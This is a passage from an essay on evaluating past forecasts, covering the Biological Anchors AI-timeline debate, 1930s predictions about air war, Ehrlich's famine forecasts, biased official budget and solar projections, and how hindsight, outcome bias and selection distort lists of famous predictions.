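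Alexander answers that the anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The table of anchors supports him further, since at the measured growth rate all six dates fall between 2025 and 2037. But this defends the date while weakening the case for the anchors, because almost any very large number would have worked as well. The parts of the forecast that held up were the claim that more effective compute makes AI more capable and the decision to extend the trends. The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 percent, has arguably failed already. Growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute reached that anchor around 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed.

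Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a better approach to AI before the existing one could succeed in the 2050s. In 2024, developers found that models solve hard problems better when they spend more computation on each answer. Alexander considers this change too small to count, while some critics think it is the kind of new idea Yudkowsky meant. One could instead classify it as algorithmic progress without changing the model. But if every new idea counts as algorithmic progress, the term covers everything that computation doesn't explain, and forecasters have no mechanism for predicting it.

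So far, Yudkowsky's informal argument looks better than Cotra's model on the date but worse on the mechanism. He wrongly suspected that scaling up the design behind GPT-3 would stall not far beyond GPT-3's level. His case for an early date did not depend on this, because it required only that the existing approach succeed early or that a new one replace it. An argument like that is more likely to be right than a detailed model, but it is also less specific: Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI before 2050 but no distribution of dates that anyone could score.

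Cotra gave a probability distribution for when transformative AI would arrive, with about an 8 percent chance before 2030. The distribution was probably too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that the model used single values for key growth rates. Most of its spread therefore came from the biological anchors, and an error in a growth rate moved all the anchors' dates together. Some critics suspect that institutional pressure would have produced a respectable date whatever the inputs.

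Another defence is that the forecast was a soft upper bound, because someone might find a cheaper route to transformative AI than the brute-force one whose cost Cotra estimated. Cotra did make this point in the report itself. But Cotra also thought that unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and still chose 2050 as the median, which means judging a later date to be as likely as an earlier one.

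Nobody can check the date yet, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived. The retrospectives compare a 2020 forecast with newer forecasts, most of which favour earlier dates, but the newer ones can be wrong too. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's own scenario. Researchers could correct the inputs to Hansen's climate projection and then compare the model's response with the temperature that followed, whereas with Biological Anchors they can so far only correct the inputs.

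### Air war and the end of civilisation

A forecaster can also predict an event correctly but be wrong about its consequences. In a 1932 debate on disarmament in the British parliament, Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, said there was no defence against air warfare and that civilisation would be wiped out unless nations restrained it. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, said in the same debate that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would be the main cause.

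The argument was that another great war would come, air forces would bomb cities, defenders would be unable to stop them, and the destruction would bring down civilisation. The first two predictions came true. The third was partly right, since defenders shot down many bombers but could not save London, Dresden or Tokyo from heavy damage. The fourth was wrong. Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, a share similar to that of the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. It adds that aircraft, tanks and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths, and that the populations of Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war levels within about a decade. These figures are rough, but the true ones would have to be far worse to amount to a collapse.

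Heavy damage doesn't necessarily add up to collapse, because people repair things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bombers destroy 3 percent of a country's working factories each month. Without repairs, only 16 percent of the factories would be working after five years. If crews also restore a tenth of the destroyed factories each month, the working share levels off at 77 percent. A forecaster who left out repair, which is a damping feedback, could be right about the bombing and still wrongly predict collapse. In 1932 nobody could have measured the repair rate well, because no modern city had been through years of heavy air raids.

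Unlike most warnings of this kind, Baldwin's forecast got a fair test. The war came and nobody restrained air warfare, so his defenders can't claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Nuclear weapons, which arrived 13 years after his forecast, made his conclusion more plausible, but they don't show that his reasoning was right and only his timing was early. He was talking about the next war, and the bombers he knew carried explosives, incendiaries and gas.

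### When "premature" is a fair description

After Paul Ehrlich died in 2026, The New York Times called his predictions "premature" in the subheading of its obituary. The journalist Michael Fumento objected in RealClearMarkets that Ehrlich was "fundamentally mistaken". The famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not occur on anything like the scale he expected, but that alone doesn't show whether his predictions were premature or fundamentally mistaken.

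A forecast is premature if the predicted event is still getting closer for the reasons the forecaster gave, but more slowly than predicted. In the formula, the growth factor is smaller than the forecaster thought but still above 1. If it is 1 or less, the event isn't approaching, and moving the date later won't make the forecast correct. Hansen's Scenario B was premature because the warming it projected over 30 years would take about 46 years at the observed rate. Forecasts of fusion power were also premature, since researchers have missed their target dates for decades but experiments have come much closer to a working reactor.

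Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s was wrong about the direction as well as the date. Food per person rose and the world's death rate fell, so mass famine was becoming less likely. The best defense of him is that a society can eat well while it uses up its soil and groundwater, in which case the death rate would not rise until late. That could be true, but it is a different forecast, and anyone defending it should say which resource is running down, how fast, and when the shortage will start to reduce harvests.

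A date helps make a forecast testable, and missing it should lower the forecaster's credibility somewhat. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and the forecaster says that a real danger would have an 80 percent chance of striking within ten years. If it doesn't strike in that time, the reader's estimate should fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 percent. If the forecaster had said 30 percent instead of 80, the estimate would fall only to about 41 percent. "Premature" is therefore a weaker defence for someone who was confident about the date. Ehrlich said in a 1970 broadcast that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". By contrast, T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining who warned in 1932 that modern weapons might destroy civilisation, named neither a weapon nor a year, so nobody can call his warning premature.

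An error in the date can also make acting on a forecast a bad investment. Suppose a flood wall costs $100 million and will prevent $300 million of damage, and money could otherwise earn 5 percent a year. If the flood comes in ten years, preventing the damage is worth $184 million today, and the city should build the wall. If a forecaster predicts a flood in ten years but it comes in 30, the city will have spent $100 million on protection worth only $69 million, when it should have waited.

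Some actions depend on only part of a forecast. A British government that built air-raid shelters in the 1930s needed to be right only about bombing, but one that refused to fight because it expected bombing to end civilisation would have been relying on the part that proved wrong. Breeding better crops was worthwhile whether or not Ehrlich's famines were coming, but his case for compulsory population control depended on there being no other way to prevent them. Fumento blames the panic over population for forced sterilisations in India and the harsh enforcement of China's one-child policy. Both had other causes too, but it is hard to excuse such harm by saying that the forecast was early.

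The date forecast in Biological Anchors could turn out to be too late. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, someone who planned for it to arrive around 2050 might start work on AI safety too late. But the paper's full distribution included an 8 percent chance of arrival before 2030, which was already a reason to start in 2020.

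## Who makes the forecast and what rewards them

Incentives do affect forecasts, but the existence of an incentive doesn't show that it caused an error. Some critics of Biological Anchors blame its late date on where Cotra worked, not on a mistake in the model. People explain many failed forecasts this way. For example, they say consultants exaggerated the danger of Y2K because they earned money from the repairs.

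A consultant whom a developer pays to forecast traffic on a proposed toll road can produce a high forecast without lying. She can answer a convenient question, such as how many drivers will pay if nobody widens the free road beside it. She can assume that incomes will grow quickly. If the developer dislikes her result, she can keep looking for mistakes until the number is high enough. If the forecast is for 20 years ahead, she will probably never have to answer for it.

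### Choosing the question

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official economic forecaster, has to assume that the government will do what it has announced. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes later changes in policy as "the rule rather than the exception". In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts were almost exactly as forecast, so nearly all of the gap was extra spending. Some of that came from unexpectedly persistent inflation and high interest rates, and some from that autumn's budget, which raised spending on public services.

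The forecast was conditional on the government's stated policy, so the change of policy doesn't count as an error by the OBR. But a chancellor who wants to show falling debt can announce tight spending plans for later years, and the OBR has to use them even if hardly anyone believes them.

### Choosing the assumptions

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave their top rating to many securities backed by risky American mortgages. Their models gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Suppose a security fails only if prices crash in all five of its regions, each of which has a 10 percent chance of a crash. If the crashes are independent, the security has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, but if one national slump causes them all, the chance is 1 in 10. The Wall Street firms that wanted the ratings also paid for them, and a U.S.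 Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), called this conflict of interest a significant cause of the inaccurate ratings. Former employees testified that managers ignored warnings about outdated models and feared losing market share, according to Risk.net's *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*. Moody's also adjusted a new model until its predicted losses matched what the company's mortgage analysts already believed, the executive in charge told the FCIC, the official inquiry into the crisis. But people whom Wall Street did not pay for ratings made a similar assumption about house prices. The Senate report quotes a federal bank regulator that in 2004 thought a nationwide plunge unlikely, and the FCIC's *Final report* says that Alan Greenspan, then head of the central bank, thought any bubble was regional. The payments therefore explain the agencies'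 reluctance to update their models better than they explain the original assumption.

### Pressure toward an acceptable answer

Governments' forecasts of growth and budgets tend to be too optimistic. The table shows the average error in two overlapping sets of countries. The figures for 33 countries come from work by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, summarised in NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). The European figures come from Frankel and Schreger's *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013).

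| Years ahead | Growth too high, 33 countries (percentage points) | Budget balance too high, 33 countries (% of GDP) | Budget balance too high, 17 European countries (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP. That is about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so officials in effect kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

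Frankel argues that longer forecasts are more uncertain and so leave more room for wishful thinking. But an honest forecaster with an outdated model would produce the same pattern. British productivity (output per hour worked) grew 2.2 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 crisis and 0.5 percent a year in the decade after it, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*. Suppose a model assumes that growth will return to the old rate, closing half of the remaining gap each year. It forecasts growth of 1.35 percent next year, 1.8 percent the year after and 2.0 percent in the third year. If growth stays at 0.5 percent, these forecasts are too high by 0.85, 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error is larger for years further ahead.

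Something like this seems to have happened at the OBR. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, show that its productivity forecasts have been persistently too high since 2010, and attribute this to a model whose forecasts keep returning to the old trend. A forecast based on the previous two years of data was more accurate at long horizons. That forecast is close to a no-change forecast of growth, so this is another case of a very simple benchmark forecasting better than a structural model.

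Tax Research UK's *The Office for Budget Responsibility is a really terrible economic forecaster* (2021) gives a different explanation, that the OBR supplies whatever forecast the chancellor wants. The evidence mostly goes against this. The OBR overestimated annual growth five years ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but a range of other forecasters made similar errors, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. The OBR underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 points, the financial news service MNI reported, which a forecaster trying to please the chancellor would have little reason to do.

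These results weaken Flyvbjerg's argument that honest mistakes should scatter around zero. An honest forecaster can make the same mistake every year if the model stays the same, and several forecasters can make the same one if they all expect the old trend to return.

The euro's budget rules provide a better test because they gave some governments a motive that others lacked. Euro members are supposed to keep deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and they face embarrassment and possible sanctions if they don't. Frankel and Schreger found that before the financial crisis, euro-area governments only once forecast a deficit above that limit two years ahead. Yet they broke the limit more often than European countries outside the euro did. Among countries already over 3 percent, euro members underestimated the next year's deficit by 1.7 percent of GDP more than non-euro countries did. This comparison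 accounts for the state of each economy and for shocks that hit all the countries in the same year.

Some of the 1.7 percent probably reflects how badly the 2009 crisis hit certain euro members, as Frankel and Schreger acknowledge. The shortage of forecasts above 3 percent is harder to explain away, since it predates the crisis and there is no reason an outdated model would produce so few forecasts above that particular number.

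Pressure can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Studies that Frankel and Schreger cite found that Canada underestimated its deficits until the early 1990s and then overestimated them for a decade, perhaps because stricter budget arrangements had made the consequences of missing a target worse. The usual remedy is to have someone with less at stake make the forecasts. Euro countries with an independent forecasting body had less biased forecasts, and NBER reports that Chile, which reformed its budget institutions in 2000, avoided excessive optimism even in booms.

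### Who keeps score

A weather service can't hide wishful thinking for long, because anyone can compare its forecast with the next day's weather. Frequent scores also help forecasters find small improvements, since a 1 percent improvement is detectable over thousands of forecasts but not over three. In an interview about the review he wrote with colleagues, Peter Bauer credits the progress of weather forecasting to steady advances in many areas instead of a few big discoveries.

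Economic forecasters have far fewer results to learn from than weather forecasters. The law requires the OBR to assess its own accuracy every year, but it must wait five years to check a five-year forecast. Only three separate five-year periods have passed since 2010, while a weather centre has scored its forecasts on nearly 6,000 days. Scoring did lead the OBR to correct its forecasts, but slowly. It made a large cut to its growth forecasts in 2017, and in November 2025 it lowered its forecast for productivity growth by another 0.3 percentage points (BBC News, *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, 2025).

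The International Energy Agency (IEA) has underestimated solar power for even longer. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the agency's annual outlooks, going back to 2002, with what happened, and every outlook he checked had solar installations hardly growing or even shrinking, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). In 2018 the agency's main scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Actual additions passed 600 gigawatts in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. One scenario in the agency's 2025 outlook again has additions levelling off, at an average of 540 gigawatts a year through 2035, according to pv magazine. It is too early to say whether that scenario is also wrong.

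The agency can reply that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario in 2018 assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired, so a change in policy wouldn't mean the scenario had failed. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* that the scenario made little sense even on those terms. If policy had caused the rapid growth, keeping the policy should have sustained it. Falling costs should also have attracted more buyers. The world had roughly 500 gigawatts of solar in 2018, so adding a steady 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years would multiply the total by five. Panel costs usually fall 20 to 25 percent with each doubling, so they would drop by 40 to 50 percent over that period. The agency updated its starting point every year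 but still projected roughly flat annual additions from there.

In the solar trade publication pv magazine, *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* blames the agency's low solar forecasts on its historical alignment with oil, gas and coal. But researchers at LUT University in Finland, also writing in pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand since 1993 were largely accurate, so the problem wasn't general incompetence or a wish for more energy use. Forecasters who serve the solar industry also guess low. According to pv magazine, BloombergNEF's forecasts at the start of each year have averaged about 10 percent below that year's actual installations since 2011. The magazine thinks forecasters want to appear "measured and mature". BloombergNEF's error is much smaller and covers a much shorter horizon, so a shared taste for caution may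 explain why the agency's forecasts were too low, but not why they were so far off.

Academic modellers made the same mistake about costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, while the actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of about 23 percent, but costs fell by about 80 percent. Modellers had added minimum costs and limits on how fast solar could spread, partly to stop their models from producing implausible booms, and these constraints always made the projections more pessimistic about solar. Social pressure may have helped keep them in place. Even after costs had fallen this far, an energy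 researcher named Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 percent fall in ten years.

### The charge against Biological Anchors

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the date Biological Anchors would forecast. If Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, some other number would have changed to keep the result respectable. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit.

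Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra did the work, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient number. She adjusted that study's figure downward but said so openly, and adjusting it upward would still have given too late a date. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened the forecast with about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so there had evidently been other ways to get an earlier date.

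Yudkowsky made a broader charge against Cotra's employer in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy's long timelines had controlled its funding, and asked for evidence that people with shorter ones had any real influence before ChatGPT made such views respectable in late 2022. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report, which implied shorter timelines, two months after ChatGPT appeared. That timing looks suspicious, but someone who had worked on the report replied that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the nearly final text was ready well before ChatGPT.

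Another reply described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this confidential. They feared others would hear that AI was important but miss that it was dangerous. If that recollection is right, public forecasts may have been later than some private ones for reasons other than wanting to look respectable. The recollection doesn't show that anyone altered Cotra's figures.

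The best reply to the charge is that Cotra published the model along with its weak points. Openness can't rule out unconscious bias, but it let Crox and others replace the doubtful numbers without having to determine whether Cotra was biased.

### Alarm and caution

Activists have an incentive to exaggerate, as critics often charge, because alarm attracts attention and donations. But experts can face the opposite incentive. *Climate Change Prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how earlier climate projections had turned out and concluded that scientists had tended to err toward caution. It attributed this to professional norms of restraint, which make scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one.

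The finding does not seem to hold for every quantity. The temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested were too warm about as often as too cool, so they did not lean toward caution. Brysse and colleagues also do not refute the charge against activists, because campaigners and members of scientific panels answer to different audiences. The same person can fill both roles, writing a careful paper and then an alarming newspaper article about it. Knowing that a forecaster works on climate is therefore not enough to tell whether their incentives favor caution or alarm.

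### What a motive adds

Forecasters on each side usually have a motive. Solar advocates had as much reason to predict rapid growth as fossil-fuel interests had to predict slow growth, and the advocates were right. Castle and colleagues were recommending their own forecasting method to a parliamentary committee, but anyone with the data can recalculate the forecast errors.

Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A disinterested forecaster would publish it 90 percent of the time if it were sound and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so seeing it published should raise the reader's estimate to 82 percent. A forecaster with a strong motive would publish it either way, so the reader should neither raise the estimate because it was published nor lower it because of the motive.

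Now suppose the reader can check the argument with a test that 95 percent of sound arguments and 5 percent of unsound ones pass. If the argument passes, the estimated probability that it is sound rises to 99 percent for the disinterested forecaster and 95 percent for the motivated one. The check reduces the difference the motive makes from 32 percentage points to about 4.

Knowing a forecaster's motive still helps in deciding which assumptions to check first and in which direction they are likely to be wrong. If forecasters without the motive make the same error, as they did with British productivity, the motive probably isn't the main cause. Motive should count for more when outsiders can't check the work, for example when a forecaster runs a model many times and publishes only one result.

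## How hindsight and selection shape the list of famous cases

A modeller who publishes only one of many runs can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Writers who retell old forecasts can do the same, because they pick a handful out of thousands and already know how each turned out.

Suppose an engineer tells a company that the dam above its warehouses has a 10 percent chance of failing this winter. Draining the reservoir would cost $3 million, and a flood would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the company leaves the reservoir full, and then the dam fails.

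A manager who now thinks the danger had looked more like 50 percent shows hindsight bias. A shareholder who accepts the 10 percent figure and agrees that draining would have cost more than the expected loss, but still calls the decision stupid because the warehouses flooded, shows outcome bias. Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then looking for what they share. A journalist does this by writing a book about dams that burst, finding that engineers had warned about most of them, and concluding that such warnings are usually right. Even if the journalist gets every probability right and judges every decision fairly, the book leaves out the dams that engineers warned about but that held.

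### Knowing how it ended

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reported the founding experiments on hindsight. He gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. He chose an obscure event so that nobody would know the result. One group read only the account and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each of these groups got a different ending, so at least three were false.

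| Outcome | Estimate from students told nothing | Estimate from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

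This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a British victory is some evidence that the British had been the stronger side, as Fischhoff acknowledged. He therefore asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students did. He asked another group to guess the uninformed students' ratings, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high, so they overestimated how well people could have foreseen the outcome.

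The ending students were told also changed which facts seemed important to them. They rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats scored 5.8 among students told that the British had won, 4.1 among those told that the Gurkas had won, and 4.3 among those not told who won.

This second effect is probably more serious for famous forecasts, because people study them to learn which features made them succeed or fail. The world's food supply tripled, so Paul Ehrlich's low opinion of the Green Revolution now looks like the decisive flaw in his famine forecast. If a plant disease had wiped out the new wheat, historians would probably quote his remarks about resistant pests to explain why he was right.

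Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations among 890 participants, which is fairly large for psychology. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025.

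Whether researchers find hindsight bias may depend on what they ask. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations moved toward what had happened, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. The evidence for distorted memory therefore looks stronger than the evidence that past events always come to seem inevitable. Memory matters less for famous forecasts, since anyone can look up what the forecaster wrote. But readers still have to reconstruct how plausible the rival views looked at the time, which they can't settle from any document.

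*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce the bias.

### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched pairs, success added 0.70 points.

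The students were given the 8 percent figure and did not have to guess how risky the operation had looked, which separates outcome bias from hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed outcome bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each shown only one ending. Ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the original students, most of these people thought the result should count. Only 44 thought it should not, and they too gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96). For most people, then, outcome bias may reflect a sincere view about how to judge decisions more than a mistake.

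Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when nobody else knows what the decision maker knew, but not when all the probabilities are known.

People also judge those who ignore a warning by the outcome. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a sure $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, officials who dismiss a sound warning of a 10 percent danger will look sensible nine times in ten.

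### A worked example of selection

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts issue 100 warnings of disaster and ten come true. Only some of the 100 warnings include a mechanism with numerical estimates.

| | Came true | Did not come true | Total | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified mechanism | 8 | 30 | 38 | 21% |
| No quantified mechanism | 2 | 60 | 62 | 3% |
| All warnings | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

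Of the 38 warnings with a quantified mechanism, 8 came true, so a new warning of this kind has about a 21 percent chance of coming true. A book about only the ten vindicated warnings will correctly report that 80 percent of them had a quantified mechanism, and a reader may mistake that figure for the chance that a new warning will come true.

The 80 percent figure doesn't even show that the mechanism matters. If 72 of the 90 false warnings had also included a mechanism, the book would contain the same ten cases. Yet only 8 of the 80 warnings with a mechanism would have come true, the same rate as for warnings without one.

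A book about failed predictions can also mislead. In the table, warnings with numbers came true more than six times as often as warnings without them. But a writer who looks only at the failures will find 30 carefully quantified warnings and might conclude that careful numbers are worthless.

Together, the two books show that a quantified mechanism was 2.4 times as common among true warnings as among false ones (80 percent against 33 percent). To estimate how likely a warning with such a mechanism is to come true, the reader also needs to know how often warnings come true in general. If that base rate were 1 percent instead of 10, a warning with a quantified mechanism would come true only about 2 percent of the time. Readers can't get the base rate from either book, because each author decided in advance to include only one kind of outcome.

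### Lone prophets and comic quotations

Real collections are more misleading than these imaginary books, because authors don't retell every success or every failure. They prefer successes in which one person saw what everybody else missed, and failures that sound ridiculous in a single sentence. They tend to leave out forecasts that were correct but unremarkable. Carl Sagan's fear that smoke from Kuwait would cool much of the Northern Hemisphere became a standard example of scientific alarmism, while few people mention the British and German teams who predicted roughly what happened. People on both sides of the debate over AI risk also quote past forecasts selectively.

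Newspapers also single out forecasters after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, collected headlines about forecasters after the 2008 financial crisis, among them "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". Other headlines blamed forecasters for events they had missed. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn people before the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015.

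This is the same forecaster's dilemma that distorted the tests of record heat. Lerch and colleagues simulated a well-informed forecaster and an exaggerator who always added a large fixed amount to the first one's forecasts. The exaggerator's mean squared error was about ten times as large across all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67) but smaller across the most extreme 5 percent (1.61 against 2.12).

Luck can also make people look like prophets. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* points out that a person who guesses eight coin tosses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right. If 2,560 pundits guess, about ten should have perfect records.

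### Why a correct extreme call can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they also make more of the correct predictions of extreme events.

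A simple model shows how this works. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before each outcome, two forecasters see a clue, which equals the outcome plus a random error of the same typical size. Since half of the clue's variation is noise, the best forecast is half the clue. The careful forecaster uses that, and the overreacting one forecasts the whole clue. Call anything above 2 extreme. About 228 of 10,000 outcomes will be extreme, and the two records will look roughly like this:

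| In 10,000 forecasts | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Predictions of an extreme outcome | 23 | 786 |
| Correct predictions of an extreme outcome | 14 | 144 |
| Share of extreme predictions that were correct | 60% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme events as the other, but is no better overall than someone who predicts the average every time (a skill of zero). If the two types are equally common, overreacting forecasters make about 91 percent of correct extreme predictions.

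Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in forecasts of interest rates and inflation that The Wall Street Journal had collected from professional economists. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few who predicted a rise in inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

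The field data cover only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005, as a critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected. That period ended well before the 2008 crisis, so the data can't show how the economists who predicted the crisis did on other questions. However, Denrell and Fang's formal model and two laboratory experiments support the same conclusion without relying on those three years.

How much a correct extreme prediction shows about skill depends on how noisy the clues are. Denrell contrasts trading stocks with running the 100 metres, where a winner is almost certainly skilled. The weather forecasters who predicted Hurricane Sandy's strange path eight days ahead had good clues and thousands of earlier scored forecasts. An extreme prediction also deserves attention when it comes from someone with a good overall record. In the model, the careful forecaster makes few such predictions,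 but most of them are right. A correct extreme prediction is much weaker evidence when nobody has counted the person's other forecasts, as in most stories about lone prophets.

### Disasters that are hard to count

Some warnings are hard to classify as having come true or not, because people may have averted the disaster, as they possibly did with Y2K. Suppose that 20 of the 90 unfulfilled warnings in the invented example led to serious preventive work. If those 20 count as false, 10 percent of warnings came true. If they count as true, the figure is 30 percent. Leaving them out gives 10 in 80, or 12.5 percent, but this may bias the result, because people are more likely to act on well-argued warnings and the best ones may therefore be excluded. It is more honest to report the whole range, then narrow it where places that ignored a warning can be compared with places that acted on it.

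Other warnings haven't reached their deadline. Suppose experts issued 20 warnings in 2020, each predicting an event by 2050, and that ten of the events will happen, spread evenly over the 30 years. By the end of 2026, two have happened, and the other 18 warnings can't fail until 2050. Counting only the settled cases gives a success rate of 100 percent, while counting the pending ones as failures gives 10 percent. The true rate is 50 percent. An accurate count has to wait until 2050 and include all 20 warnings. A warning without a deadline can never fail, so it can't go on the list.

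The hardest case is a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it. Any surviving list of warnings about human extinction will show that none came true, however good the warnings were. Imagine 1,000 planets whose people each heard ten separate warnings of extinction. If each warning had a 10 percent chance of being right, about 350 planets would still have historians, and all of those historians would find that none of the ten warnings came true. They would find the same if every warning was baseless, though all 1,000 planets would then have historians. Some philosophers argue that survival is still some evidence of safety, because it is more likely when the warnings are baseless. Others argue that it is no evidence, because no historian could observe anything else.

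This problem excuses fewer failed forecasts than people sometimes suppose. Famines, market crashes and computer failures leave witnesses, so if a predicted one isn't on record, it didn't happen. Early in the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Only extinction would have left no one to report it. People alive in 2000 could see that neither of the other two had happened, so they could tell that his argument had failed. For warnings of extinction, the best available evidence is indirect, such as near misses, smaller disasters of the same type, and whether the early steps of the mechanism occur.

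### What a fair list needs

Whoever compiles the list has to choose the cases without using their outcomes. Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion disappears when people sort cases by forecast instead of by outcome. In the invented example, that means starting with the 38 warnings that had a quantified mechanism, which anyone could have identified at the time, and counting how many came true.

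A fixed rule, such as taking every forecast in one newspaper over ten years, can select old forecasts without regard to how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues similarly searched for all the early papers that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. Kiel and colleagues partly corrected for the selection of a single famous case by working out who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet in every possible decade. Other researchers have used fixed lists to survey forecasts in many fields.

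Someone must also judge whether each forecast had a well-measured mechanism and whether it left out an important feedback. Fischhoff's results suggest that knowing the outcome changes these judgments, even when people try to ignore it. The judges should therefore not know how the forecasts turned out. Such judges are nearly impossible to find for Ehrlich's forecasts or Y2K, so obscure forecasts are better evidence than famous ones.

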